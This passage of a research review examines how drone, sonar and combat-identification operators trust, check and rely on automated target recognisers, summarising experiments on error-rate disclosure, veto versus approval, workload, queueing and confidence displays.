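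Operators also make mistakes when they check the boxed images. At the low setting, an operator who judges 84% of these images correctly, whether or not they contain a mine, would confirm about 66 of the 78 real mines and 190 of the 1,188 false alarms. Only about a quarter of the confirmed detections would be mines, and the other 12 real mines would go unreported even though the software had boxed them and the operator had looked at them. Because mines are rare, false alarms outnumber real mines among the operator's confirmations, as they do among the software's detections. Rarity may also change how operators look at the images, since Smith and colleagues cite earlier findings that people stop searching sooner when targets are rare.

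Moving from the low setting to the high one finds 12 more mines but adds 1,188 false alarms, or 99 for each extra mine. At the software's sensitivity of about 2, a threshold strict enough that half the boxes marked real mines would miss about four mines in five. Sensitivity would have to rise to about 3.2 to reach that proportion while keeping the 78% hit rate.

### Whether false alarms hurt trust more than misses

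In the gauge experiments with several aids, false alarms generally did more damage than misses. Knocton and colleagues expected the same, but doubling the false alarms left trust unchanged. One reason may be that misses fell by as much as false alarms rose. Another may be that novices without feedback often cannot tell a false alarm from a hit. A box around a faint shadow looks plausible to someone who started identifying mines an hour ago, but trained sonar operators might see the error immediately and react more strongly.

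In a similar mine hunt in 2023, 50 students received advice from software and from a supposed human colleague whose answers were programmed. The software was wrong on about 31% of images. For one group, it gave false alarms on 25% of images and missed mines on 6%, and for the other group these rates were reversed. Neither group was told these rates. Trust in the software declined over the session by similar amounts in both groups.

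The difference appeared in how the students rated the colleague and themselves. Those whose software made fewer false alarms and more misses trusted the colleague more, though this result was only just significant (p = 0.049), and only they became more confident in themselves during the task. The researchers suggest that when the students or the colleague found a mine the software had missed, the students credited the person who found it. If so, changing the software's threshold could change whose judgement an operator follows without visibly changing the operator's trust in the software. This is a guess about behaviour, because the published results cover ratings and not decisions.

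Overall trust ratings could also hide that an operator has come to trust the software less when it draws a box around a possible target and more when it draws none. *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2009) supports the idea that trust involves more than one process. Participants looked for enemy targets in images like those a drone operator might see, after receiving a recommendation from an aid whose reliability and type of error varied. Of four theoretical models, only one with multiple processes explained their behavior. An operator given only one number, such as overall accuracy, would not know whether to adjust their response to a box or to the absence of one.

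### Soldiers and an aid that recognises friends

Telling users how often an aid was wrong had more effect in experiments on combat identification, in which a soldier decides whether a figure is an enemy before shooting. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises this work for Canada's defence research agency. The aid uses a laser on the soldier's rifle to send a query, and a transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet replies. A reply identifies the target as a friend, but no reply could mean an enemy, a neutral person or a friend whose transponder is not working.

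The number that a soldier needs from such an aid is how often an unanswered target turns out to be hostile, and that is a predictive value. It can also tell researchers how much the soldier *should* rely on the aid. If p is the probability that an unanswered target is an enemy, and d′ is the soldier's own ability to tell friend from enemy by sight, the best response bias is

c* = ln{[(1 − p)/p] × (C_F/C_M)} / d′

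where C_F is the cost of shooting a friend and C_M the cost of letting an enemy go. A negative c* favours shooting.

Suppose d′ is 1.5 and shooting a friend is as bad as failing to shoot an enemy. The best bias is then −0.92 if 80% of the targets that don't answer the transponder signal are enemies, and −0.46 if 67% are. A soldier who uses −0.7 for both relies too little on the 80% aid and too much on the 67% aid. If shooting a friend is five times as bad as failing to shoot an enemy, the best bias at 80% becomes +0.15, so a missing answer would no longer justify a shot at a target that looks equally like a friend or an enemy.

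Wang, Jamieson and Hollands developed this kind of measure and used it in their disclosure experiment, published in 2009. It improves on counting how often people agree with an aid because it compares their behaviour with what the aid's reliability warrants. Knocton and colleagues calculated bias over whole blocks, combining boxed and unboxed images, so a student who trusted both the boxes and their absence too much could have appeared unbiased.

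According to Bryant, participants had difficulty estimating the identification aid's reliability for themselves. The more reliable they believed it was, the more they trusted it, and those who trusted it more relied on it more. When they learned its true reliability, both their trust and their reliance became more appropriate. Bryant infers that trust links belief to reliance, because belief and reliance were not themselves strongly correlated. This is plausible, but such correlations cannot establish which came first. Bryant reports the direction of these effects but not their size.

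A second experiment changed how the aid was activated and the form of its feedback. Trust changed with them, while reliance generally did not.

The third experiment compared ways of showing the aid's reliability on the display. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson reported this line of work in a 2011 journal article. Participants were better at telling friends from enemies when reliability appeared as a graphic that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell. They relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both its reliability and its identification of the target than when the two were separate. Both results compare displays with each other, so they do not show how much better any of these displays was than one that did not disclose reliability.

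The results may differ from those of the mine hunt because people were told different things. To judge how likely a box is to mark a mine, an operator who knows the false-alarm rate also needs the hit rate and the frequency of mines, which the script did not give. A reliability figure for an identification is much easier to use in making the decision, especially when it appears beside the target.

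### Drone operators who had to judge for themselves

An experiment with drone operators shows that trust may respond little to accuracy when people have only their own experience to judge by. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, recruited 22 US Army operators of the Gray Eagle and Shadow drones. Each flew an hour-long mission in the Army's simulator, controlling the sensors of one Gray Eagle while looking for an important person in a crowded area. A new target identification system also reported the positions of enemy armoured vehicles, and the operators had to confirm or deny each report before it disappeared.

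The system was 90% accurate for 11 operators and 70% accurate for the other 11. As Wilson and colleagues describe it, the briefing asked operators to test the system and verify its alerts but did not mention an error rate. The study therefore tested different levels of reliability, not disclosure of the error rate. The researchers wanted a dependable way to produce high and low trust in later experiments.

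Neither of two established trust questionnaires showed a difference between the groups. For one of them, the report gives a t value of 3.0 and a p value of 0.77, which cannot both be right; a t value of 0.30 would fit. Operators with the better system agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when unsure. But each of these results rests on a single question, and Wilson and colleagues used a one-sided test for at least the first.

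The team had planned for an effect of 1.0 standard deviations and found one below 0.2. The pandemic limited them to 22 of the 34 people they wanted. With 11 in each group, a standard two-sided test had about a 60% chance of detecting the effect they expected and about a 7% chance of detecting one of 0.2. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.2 would take nearly 800 operators. The study is good evidence that this system did not produce the large difference in trust that the researchers expected, but weak evidence that the operators failed to notice the difference in accuracy at all.

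The missions took place in the evening, mostly after working days of more than 12 hours. Among the operators who reported the most fatigue, trust in the better system was 5.02 points higher than in the other, compared with 1.38 points among the moderately tired and 0.41 among the least tired. Wilson and colleagues suggest that tired people become more sensitive to a system's failures. They cite a simulation by Wohleber and others, in which people supervising several drones came to depend less on unreliable automation as they tired. But dividing the Army study's 22 people by system and by three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four per group on average. They also rated their fatigue after the mission, so a frustrating hour with a poor system could have affected their ratings of both fatigue and trust.

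To study fatigue, Smith and colleagues analysed data from 36 military personnel formally trained to find undersea threats. Each person searched sonar data in up to four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep. In three of the sessions, software circled possible targets and the operator accepted or rejected each one. The software's error rates were realistic and constant, but Smith and colleagues did not disclose them to the participants or publish them.

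| | Daytime session | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the software (out of 7) | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
| Correct cues rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| False cues accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |

Trust fell, but the operators accepted and rejected cues much as before and found as many targets as when they were rested. Fatigue may not be the only reason trust fell, because every session also gave them more experience of the software's mistakes, and Smith and colleagues leave open the possibility that repeated use contributed. The operators did get worse at judging when they were right, and knowing the software's error rate would not correct that. Their confidence in their own false alarms rose from 2.11 to 2.46 out of 5, while their confidence in correct detections did not change.

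The software did not help these trained operators find more targets. In the daytime, they found 79% of targets both with and without it. The students in the mine hunt also gained nothing measurable from the recogniser, though the two sets of results differ in almost every other respect.

### Which disclosures changed what

| What people learned | Trust | Behaviour | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recogniser's false-alarm rate (Knocton and colleagues) | Rose | Response bias no longer followed the recogniser's setting | No significant change |
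| The identification aid's true reliability (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands) | Better matched to the aid | Reliance closer to the best level | No result in Bryant's summary |
| Reliability on the display, in different forms (Neyedli and colleagues) | No result in Bryant's summary | More appropriate reliance when one symbol showed reliability and identity | Better discrimination with the degrading graphic |

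The only improvement in accuracy came from a display that showed reliability during the task. A rate announced beforehand can make operators more suspicious of all boxes, but accuracy rises only if they decide differently on the images where the software is wrong. An operator who knows that 94% of boxes are false still has to pick out the other 6%. The four-drone experiment fits this pattern, since information improved the students' trust ratings much more than their accuracy.

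Disclosing error rates to an operator who supervises several drones could help even if it doesn't make the operator better at reading images, because the operator could focus on the drone where checking would find the most errors. The mine hunt could not have shown this benefit. However, a false-alarm rate is a poor guide to which drone to check, and Knocton and colleagues propose testing disclosure of the positive predictive value instead.

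The predictive value is hard to know in advance because it depends on how common targets are, which is often what the mission is meant to find out. One solution is to start from an estimate and update it with each drone's confirmed results. If an operator has checked 100 boxes from a drone and confirmed six mines, the best estimate of that drone's predictive value is 6%, with a 95% range of about 3% to 12%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish the drone from one whose boxes are right 40% of the time, but not from one whose boxes are right 4% of the time.

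## More drones per operator and more decisions left to the drones

An operator who knows which drone's labels to doubt still needs time to check them. Every extra drone leaves less time for each, so designers often let the software act without asking first. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, tested how much this helps a person supervising four simulated strike drones.

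### Four strike drones and a chance to veto

Twelve people took part in the experiment at MIT, nine of them US Air Force officers or officer cadets. Each flew two half-hour missions against 19 ground targets, and a drone could fire on a target only during a 20-second window. Orders changed seven times in the quieter mission and 13 times in the busier one.

| Level | What the software did | Who armed and fired |
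|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed arrival times and deadlines in a table | Operator |
| Passive | Drew the same information as a coloured timeline | Operator |
| Active | Also flagged busy periods ahead and suggested delaying a target | Operator |
| Super active | Drew the timeline and attacked on schedule | Software, unless the operator vetoed it with up to 30 seconds' notice |

Each person used only one level, so there were three people per level.

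The super active group, whose drones fired by themselves, had the best results on several measures. In the busier mission it scored significantly higher than the active group, though not significantly higher than the other two groups. It also had the lowest total wait time, which is the time when at least one drone needed attention and was not getting it.

During the missions, some targets became off limits. A red message and a sound alerted the operator to each one, and the operator had to make sure no drone attacked it. Across all 24 missions, drones destroyed eight of these targets. The manual group made this error most often, and the super active group made it more often than the passive and active groups.

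The report's summary calls the destroyed targets friendly and mentions the error only as a drawback of the super active level, so readers could think the veto was the most dangerous arrangement. Manual firing was worse, and eight errors are too few to rank four levels (p = 0.88). Each level had about 15 chances for an error, so even three errors at one level and one at another would give a p-value of about 0.6.

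In these errors, the operator missed, forgot or ran out of time to act on a change of orders. No drone had mistaken one object for another, so the experiment provides evidence about stopping an attack in time but little about how well people check labels.

The super active operators correctly cancelled 13 attacks but used the veto box for only five. For the other eight, they deleted the target from the drone's route, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues read this as a sign that the operators understood the situation and were not just clicking boxes. The operators may also have preferred to act at once instead of waiting for a countdown.

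How well the super active level scores depends on the penalty for a wrongful strike. The scoring formula deducted 45 points for each one, as many as an average correct strike earned and roughly 4% of a perfect score. An air force that considered one wrongful strike as bad as ten missed targets could rank the four levels differently using the same data.

The active level performed worst in the busier mission, although it was meant to relieve the operator. It warned of busy periods several minutes ahead, which led people to keep requesting delays and rearranging the whole schedule while drones needed their immediate attention. Reading and acting on advice about workload leaves less time for checking.

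### If the operator does nothing

Silence from a busy operator blocks an action under approval and lets it through under a veto. Let *q* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, *g* the chance that the operator gets to it in time, and *u* the chance that an operator who looks catches the error. If operators never reject a correct proposal, then:

- under approval, wrong actions happen at a rate of *qg*(1 − *u*), and correct ones fail to happen at a rate of (1 − *q*)(1 − *g*)
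- under a veto, wrong actions happen at a rate of *q*(1 − *gu*), and every correct one happens

Suppose that 8% of proposals are wrong and that a look catches 80% of the errors.

| Per 100 proposals | Wrong actions under approval | Correct actions lost under approval | Wrong actions under a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator reaches 90% in time | 1.4 | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| Operator reaches 50% in time | 0.8 | 46 | 4.8 |

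As the operator gets busier, requiring approval for each action loses more correct actions, while letting the drones act unless the operator vetoes them lets through more wrong ones. Which is better depends on what the drones are doing. If they are photographing houses after a flood, losing 46 photographs in 100 could ruin the mission, and a few wrong ones hardly matter. Wrong actions matter much more if the drones are attacking vehicles, because they could hit a friendly one.

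The advantage of approval also depends on the operator checking each proposal before approving it. An operator who approves everything unseen lets all eight wrong actions through, more than in any case in the table. A hurried operator has a reason to do this, because under approval an unanswered proposal stays on the screen and holds up a drone.

### Labels to confirm and labels to correct

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, compared these arrangements in a task much closer to target recognition. In each five-minute mission, four simulated drones searched desert towns for soldiers. The operator had to mark each soldier as friendly, enemy or neutral, then choose a route free of enemies for a convoy. The drones missed two of 26 targets and, when they did the labelling, mislabelled two of the 24 they found. The researchers told participants to expect about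 90% reliability.

The researchers analysed data from 41 people, each of whom flew one mission in each of four conditions. In the manual condition, the drones photographed targets and the operator labelled them. In the advice condition, a message suggested a label, but the operator had to select one. In the consent condition, the drone selected the label and the operator confirmed or changed it. In the veto condition, the drone filed the label as solved, and the operator could open and change it afterwards.

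| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Wrong routes chosen (of 41) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Accuracy, workload and distress were significantly better in the consent and veto conditions than in the other two. Consent and veto did not differ significantly on any of the three. A suggestion alone saved people almost no work, because they still had to study the picture and select the label. One participant said it still felt like manual work.

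The pattern was different for the drones' mistakes, because people corrected wrong labels less often the more the drones did. They corrected the fewest labels and found the fewest missed targets in the veto condition. In the results, people corrected more labels in the advice condition than in the consent condition, although Rebensky and colleagues say in their discussion that consent was best for this. People did better with consent than with veto on both measures, which fits the idea that having to click prompts at least some people to look.

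It is harder to tell how much the people added to the software, because the accuracy score could cover all 26 targets or only the 24 that the drones found. Accepting every label without looking would have identified 22 targets correctly, which is 85% of all the targets but 92% of those the drones found. People in the consent condition therefore did better than this if the score covers all the targets, but slightly worse if it covers only those the drones found.

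Wrong routes matter most for the convoy, but only seven occurred in 164 missions. Even the largest difference, four against none, gives a p-value no lower than 0.125 in a paired test.

Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the conditions. However, Rebensky and colleagues excluded six people from the analysis because their trust ratings or number of manual photographs were far from average. Those six may have trusted the drones far too much or far too little, and such people are the most important to include when studying calibration.

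The researchers counted manual photographs as a sign of distrust. People took most of them in the advice and consent conditions, where they also found more of the targets that the drones had missed. Since the drones did miss targets, many of those photographs were good supervision.

Operators here also had more time to use their veto than those in the MIT experiment. A wrong label stayed on the map until someone changed it, so an operator could catch up on corrections during a quiet minute, whereas a strike cannot be corrected afterwards.

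### Watching one, two or four video feeds

The two experiments above kept the number of drones at four. *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009) varied the number of video feeds. In its first experiment, 24 people looked for vehicles and other military targets in real footage from very small drones, without help from software. They found about 75% of the targets whether they watched one, two or four feeds, but their average number of false alarms rose from 1.4 with one feed to 2.2 with two and 4.8 with four.

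The total rose because four feeds show four times as much ground, which gave people more chances to be wrong. Per feed, the false alarms came to 1.4, 1.1 and 1.2, so people were about as careful with each feed as before.

In the second experiment, 18 people watched five-minute simulated flights over a city. Each flight passed 250 parked vehicles, and the targets were ten sport-utility vehicles with open tailgates.

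| Feeds | Targets found | Average number missed | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 0.25 of 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 96.0% | 0.8 of 20 | 23 |
| 4 | 90.8% | 3.7 of 40 | 56 |

The detection rate fell by only seven points between one feed and four, but the number of missed targets rose about fifteenfold.

Some participants also had software that drew the corners of a square around suspected targets. The better version marked 90% of the targets with two false alarms per flight, and the poorer one marked 60% with five. Neither significantly affected detection or workload. Carretta and colleagues suggest this was because participants were already finding nearly every target and had to scan all the screens anyway to see the marks. With only six people per version, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit.

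The same result is good evidence that people kept searching for targets themselves instead of relying only on the software, even at the heaviest workload in the experiment. With four feeds and the poorer software, they found 89.6% of the targets, so they must have found at least 74% of those the software had left unmarked. They also made very few false alarms.

More feeds also mean smaller pictures if the screen stays the same size. In a third experiment, 16 people watching four feeds averaged 3.3 false alarms with small pictures and 1.9 with large ones. They found 68% of the targets with either size. With a single feed, picture size made no significant difference.

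Rogers and Khasawneh (2019), in *Understanding Reliance and Trust in Decision Aids for UAV Target Identification*, set out to vary the number of drones and how reliable people thought the drones' sensors were. Thirty students searched for red dots in simulated terrain, once with two drones and once with four. The software detected 90% of the targets for half of the students, who were told the sensors were new, and 50% for the other half, who were told the sensors were old or worn out. An eye tracker recorded how long each student looked at the drones' video.

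Students with the poor sensors trusted the software less, spent significantly longer looking at the video, and tagged targets less well. Trust ratings and gaze were moderately correlated. Frustration was the only workload measure higher with the poor sensors, so the extra looking apparently did not make the job feel harder overall.

Rogers and Khasawneh were still collecting data and reported results only for four drones, so they did not compare four drones with two. Real and stated reliability also changed together, so the students may have looked longer because of what they had heard about the sensors, because they noticed the missed dots, or both. Looking at the video was also part of the search, so the extra time is not the same as time spent checking labels that the software had already assigned.

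### Flight paths for eight drones

Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, compared teams with four drones and teams with eight. Twenty-eight people searched for survivors of a simulated tornado in Houston and delivered supplies to them in four 12-minute missions. The software recommended flight paths but did not identify anything, so the results apply to target labels only by analogy.

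The recommendations appeared two to four at a time. Participants could click each one to see its route before deciding, or accept or reject the whole set unseen. If they accepted a set unseen, the software chose one of its routes at random. The recommendations alternated between good and poor in three-minute blocks, and the poor ones could send a drone through smoke or out of the search area. Nobody told the participants that the quality would change.

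Participants looked at the routes in 81% of the 841 sets. They rejected 96 sets without looking and accepted only 23 without looking (2.7% of all sets), so the plainest form of overreliance was rare. After looking, they accepted good recommendations 2.7 times as often as poor ones.

Participants also rated their trust from 1 to 5 by pressing a key when prompted, about every 30 seconds during the mission. They were more likely to accept a set unseen when their latest rating was high. This is unusually direct evidence that trust and behaviour change together from moment to moment. But the test treats 749 responses from only 28 people as independent, so it overstates how certain the link is. Part of the link could also reflect stable differences between people, since some may both trust the system more and accept more sets unseen than others.

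Early experience mattered too. When a mission began with poor recommendations, people rejected more of the good ones later in that mission.

Participants found 91% of survivors with four drones and 83% with eight. The search area also nearly doubled, with the same 20 survivors in it, so the fall may have little to do with supervising more drones. Participants worked harder with eight drones, interacting with them about 43 times per mission instead of 34, but they could not give each drone as much attention, and interactions per drone fell from 8.6 to 5.4.

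Yet the number of drones had no detectable effect on trust or on how people responded to recommendations. Hartzler and colleagues think the workload was still low enough for people to check almost everything. Checking also took only a click and a glance at a line on a map.

Accepting a recommendation late could make a drone fly farther, because the software calculated each route from the drone's position at the time and did not update it. The drone had to fly back to that position before it could start the route.

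### Pilots, decoys and misleading confidence scores

A follow-up, *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), used the same trust rating in an F-16 simulator. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience each commanded four drones in missions against enemy air defences. This time the software did classify targets. A tablet combined the drones' sensor data into a confidence score for each of the five radar signals in a mission. Participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack the source as a real target rather than a decoy. They could check the score against each drone's readings, and they learned after each decision whether they had been right.

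Average trust was 3.8 out of 5 in missions where most or all of the scores were accurate, and 2.4 in the others. Compliance with the recommendations also fell when the scores were poor, as calibration requires. But participants identified fewer signals correctly in those missions, so lower trust did not fully protect them from misleading scores. Scielzo and Lin analysed compliance and accuracy, which don't show how often people opened the individual readings, so someone who misread the readings would look the same as someone who never checked them.

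Scielzo and Lin conclude that accuracy early in a mission anchors trust, but their comparison doesn't cleanly separate early accuracy from overall accuracy. By their description, the mission that began well had three accurate scores out of five, and the one that began badly had two. For two of the missions, their table also gives the scores in a different order from that description, which makes the conclusion harder to assess.

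The experiment also doesn't establish how workload affects compliance. In half the missions, some fishing boats turned hostile and the participant had to fly around them, but the researchers suspect that this was not demanding enough. In one of the four missions, people who reported a higher workload complied with fewer recommendations and identified fewer signals correctly. Compliance would have risen with workload if busy people had simply accepted whatever the tablet recommended. However, the scores in that mission were mostly wrong, so some of the people who complied less may have reported a higher workload because resisting bad advice was hard work.

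### How one check holds up the other drones

A simple queue shows why load ought to reduce checking. The drones in Rebensky and colleagues' experiment reported 24 targets in five minutes, or one every 12.5 seconds. Suppose that a careful check takes five seconds on average. Checking everything then occupies 40% of the operator's time. If reports arrive at random and the length of a check varies in the way the simplest queueing model assumes, the average report waits

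*W* = ρ*s* / (1 − ρ)

seconds before the operator gets to it, where *s* is the average length of a check and ρ is the share of time spent checking. With four drones the wait is 3.3 seconds. With eight it is 20 seconds, and with ten the queue grows without limit.

An operator can shorten the queue by checking fewer labels. In the table, 8% of the labels are wrong, a check catches 80% of the errors, and the operator randomly picks which labels to check.

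| | Time spent checking | Average wait | Wrong labels let through per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 drones, check everything | 40% | 3.3 s | 5 |
| 8 drones, check everything | 80% | 20 s | 9 |
| 8 drones, check half | 40% | 3.3 s | 28 |
| 12 drones, check a third | 40% | 3.3 s | 51 |

If the number of drones triples and the wait stays the same, about eleven times as many errors get through, because the operator has more wrong labels to find and checks a smaller share of them. The same thing happens without extra drones if fog makes the labels worse at the same time that the drones need more help with navigation.

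An operator who checks less in this situation may still be well calibrated. If three drones are waiting, a five-second look adds 15 drone-seconds of delay, so fewer labels justify a check under the rule for when a look is worthwhile. It then matters which checks the operator drops. If the half of the labels still checked with eight drones contains 80% of the errors, 17 wrong labels get through per hour instead of 28.

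The MIT experiment offers the clearest support. Its operators failed to stop eight wrongful strikes, one in the quieter missions and seven in the busier ones, a significant difference. The busier missions had more wrongful strikes to stop, nominally 36 against 24, but the failure rate still rose from about 4% to 19%.

Queueing caused little of the delay in that experiment. Waiting for the operator to finish with another drone made up 5% of all wait time in the quieter missions and 11% in the busier ones, while 63% and 72% came from operators not realising that a drone needed them. Some left a drone circling over a target for minutes. The division is rough, because the researchers counted a delay as queueing only if the operator turned to the waiting drone promptly after finishing with another. It still suggests that faster checks alone would not have solved the problem, because operators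 who had lost track of a drone never considered whether to check it.

Overloaded operators reacted in two ways. One operator gave up on a single drone, which circled for more than seven minutes and missed its three remaining targets, while at least two of the others stayed close to their best paths. Another tried to keep all four drones going and did badly with all of them until he sent one home. An operator who applied the first strategy to target labels would accept or ignore every label from one drone. That could work well if the operator chose the drone by its reliability, but in these cases the choice seems to have come from confusion about where a drone should go next.

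Long missions may make operators rely less on automation, the opposite of the effect predicted from the queue. In *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance* (2016), 131 people supervised several simulated drones for two hours with a decision aid. Their performance and engagement declined, and so did their reliance on the aid, though less when the aid was reliable. The load in this study came from monotony, so the result does not contradict the queue-based prediction, but it shows that struggling operators do not always rely more on the software.

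The most relevant quantity is the share of wrong target labels that people open as the number of drones rises, and none of these experiments measured it. Hartzler and colleagues came closest and saw no change between four drones and eight, though an effect may appear only at higher loads. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots of various kinds, but the supervisor's workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold.

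Some designers now have software check the detections. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), an operator types a request, such as finding out whether a house is on fire, and a separate software agent for each drone verifies what that drone has found. The operator receives the locations and the camera frames. Because the agents work in parallel, they remove most of the queue. But an agent catches a detector's error only if it doesn't fail on the same image too, and the operator can judge whether both failed only by opening the frames.

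## Interface cues that help operators decide when to check

An operator who cannot open every image must choose which ones to open based mostly on what the main screen shows. Designers can add cues to that screen, or to the operator's headset, that point to the labels most worth checking. Researchers have tested several kinds of cue, often on machines other than drones.

| Cue | What the operator sees or hears | What it should change | Where researchers tested it |
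|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A different voice, name or look for each machine | Which machine the operator blames for an error | Smart home, simulated drones |
| Confidence | How likely this label is to be right | Which labels the operator opens | Simulated drones, satellite data, baggage X-rays |
| Alert | An icon beside the machine that needs help | Which machine the operator turns to next | Simulated robots |
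| Adaptive prompt | A warning after a questionable choice | Whether the operator keeps accepting labels | One simulated drone |
| Timing | The label appears sooner or later | Whether the operator forms a view first | View from one simulated drone |

### A separate voice for each component

An identity cue should help the operator remember which drone made which mistake. In the smart-home experiment by Lopez and colleagues, giving each of the four rooms its own voice, rather than using one voice for the whole house, limited distrust to the failing room but did not significantly change how often people used the automation.

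The averages at the end of the experiment make the four voices look less helpful than that result suggests.

| After the living room became unreliable | One voice | Four voices |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the living-room system (out of 100) | 21 | 24 |
| Average trust in the other three systems | 65 | 42 |
| Trials in which people automated the living room | 28% | 22% |
| Trials in which people automated each other room | 51% | 35% |

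The other three systems never failed, so high trust in them was correct. People who heard one voice rated the good systems 44 points above the bad one, while people who heard four voices rated them 18 points above it. The four-voice group kept its opinions of the systems separate, as component-specific trust requires, but its ratings were further from the systems' real reliability. An identity cue for drones should widen the gap in operators' trust between good drones and bad ones, and this experiment gives no evidence that separate voices do so.

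The voices also added little information, because both assistants named the room after every automated task, with messages such as "I was not able to correctly adjust the lights in the living room". Participants also had much more freedom in how to use the automation than an operator with several drones waiting. They had no deadline, felt very sure that they could set the lights themselves, and rarely corrected a setting after handing it over. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people may judge components separately only when they have this much freedom.

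In the closest evidence from drones, Kluck and colleagues found that giving each drone a different appearance did not stop distrust of one from spreading to the others. Separate voices for the drones would also compete with radio traffic. A more serious problem arises when two drones look or sound different but run the same recognition software, because the operator is then more likely to treat a shared fault as specific to one drone. Designers could avoid this by marking the software version instead of the aircraft, for example with the same coloured border around every drone that uses it.

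### Graded alarms

A plain alarm reports a threat or no threat. A graded alarm adds levels in between, so a weak detection looks or sounds different from a strong one. The software's sensitivity stays the same, but the operator learns more about each report.

Suppose a recogniser examines 1,000 images, 300 of which contain a threat.

| Report | Real threats | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
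| Plain alarm | 270 | 102 | 73% |
| Graded alarm: "danger" | 180 | 12 | 94% |
| Graded alarm: "warning" | 90 | 90 | 50% |

With the plain alarm, an operator has 372 reports that all look alike. With the graded alarm, the operator can open only the 180 "warning" images, about half the total, and still see 90 of the 102 false alarms.

Grading may also protect trust. The plain alarm falsely signals a definite threat 102 times, and the graded alarm does so only 12 times. The graded alarm's other 90 false alarms are warnings, which the operator has no reason to take as certain. This fits the suggestion by Yang and colleagues, from their four-drone task, that graded alarms may weaken the cry-wolf effect. Their finding concerns moment-to-moment changes in trust, so it does not establish that operators made better choices about which images to open.

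Extra alarm levels can also make operators perform worse. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, a study of subway security, compared a two-level alarm (danger or safe) with a four-level one (danger, warning, possible-safe and safe). With the two-level alarm, operators got better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones as the software became more reliable. With the four-level alarm, they did best when the software was 80% reliable, and at 90% they did worse than the software alone. The less certain labels may have led operators to overrule the software when it was right. If the same happens with drones, graded labels would work better with a moderately reliable recogniser than with a highly reliable one.

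### When the displayed confidence is accurate

Some systems attach a percentage to each label. The percentage is accurate if it matches how often such labels are correct. For example, about 90 of every 100 labels marked "90%" should be correct.

Suppose three recognisers each label 100 vehicles and get 80 right. Each gives 60 of its labels a confidence of 90% and the other 40 a confidence of 65%. An operator who is right 85% of the time after looking checks only the 40 labels marked 65%.

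| Recogniser | Correct among the 60 marked "90%" | Correct among the 40 marked "65%" | Correct after the operator's checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate confidence | 54 | 26 | 88 |
| Confidence unrelated to correctness | 48 | 32 | 82 |
| Misleading confidence | 42 | 38 | 76 |

Accepting every label unseen would give 80 correct answers, and opening every image would give 85. If the displayed confidence is accurate, the operator gets more correct answers than either approach by opening only 40 images. Making 40 checks based on misleading confidence gives fewer correct answers than making none, because the checked labels were nearly all correct already. The operator would not discover this without also opening some of the images marked "90%".

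Confidence figures can help an operator choose which of a drone's labels to check only if they differ between labels as well as being accurate. If a recogniser marked every label "80%" and was right 80% of the time, its figures would be perfectly accurate, but they would only help the operator choose between that drone and another.

Testing whether confidence scores are accurate also takes many labels. If 54 of 60 labels marked "90%" are correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 80% and 95%. Results from a test over desert may also be a poor guide to accuracy over snow. Cancro and colleagues therefore favour showing how closely the current input resembles the software's training data. They think an operator should disregard high confidence when the input is probably unlike anything in that data. They also note that researchers use "confidence" to mean different things,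 including past accuracy and the closeness of this match. A drone display that shows a percentage should state which of the two it measures.

### Confidence behind a click

*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025) describes a satellite task in which 12 people supervised software that searched satellite data for moving troops. Two classifications appeared every 30 seconds, red for troop movement and blue for none. Participants could ignore a classification or open a review screen with a visual image, a thermal image, some data from the satellite and a statement of the software's confidence. They then agreed or disagreed with the classification. Meanwhile, they had to choose places on a map for the satellites to photograph, so each review took time from that job.

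The software was right 67% of the time in some sessions and 84% in others, and nobody told participants which. Its stated confidence matched this reliability only some of the time, and the wording ranged from terse and robotic to natural.

This arrangement resembles a drone operator's job more closely than most, because opening the evidence was optional and had a downside. But the confidence statement was on the review screen, so participants saw it only after deciding to check. It could affect whether they agreed with a classification, but not whether they checked that particular classification. To help operators decide when to check, the confidence statement has to appear beside the label on the main screen.

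Rindfuss and colleagues do not report a separate effect of the confidence statement. They used the task to build a model that predicts trust from brain activity, heart rate, eye movements and behaviour. They fitted it to 2,304 trust ratings collected every 45 seconds, and its typical error on trials left out of the fitting was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of classifications that people reviewed, ignored or reopened helped predict trust, which suggests that checking and trust were correlated to some extent. The model was less accurate for people whose data were not used to fit it, and operators are unlikely to wear six kinds of sensor on duty.

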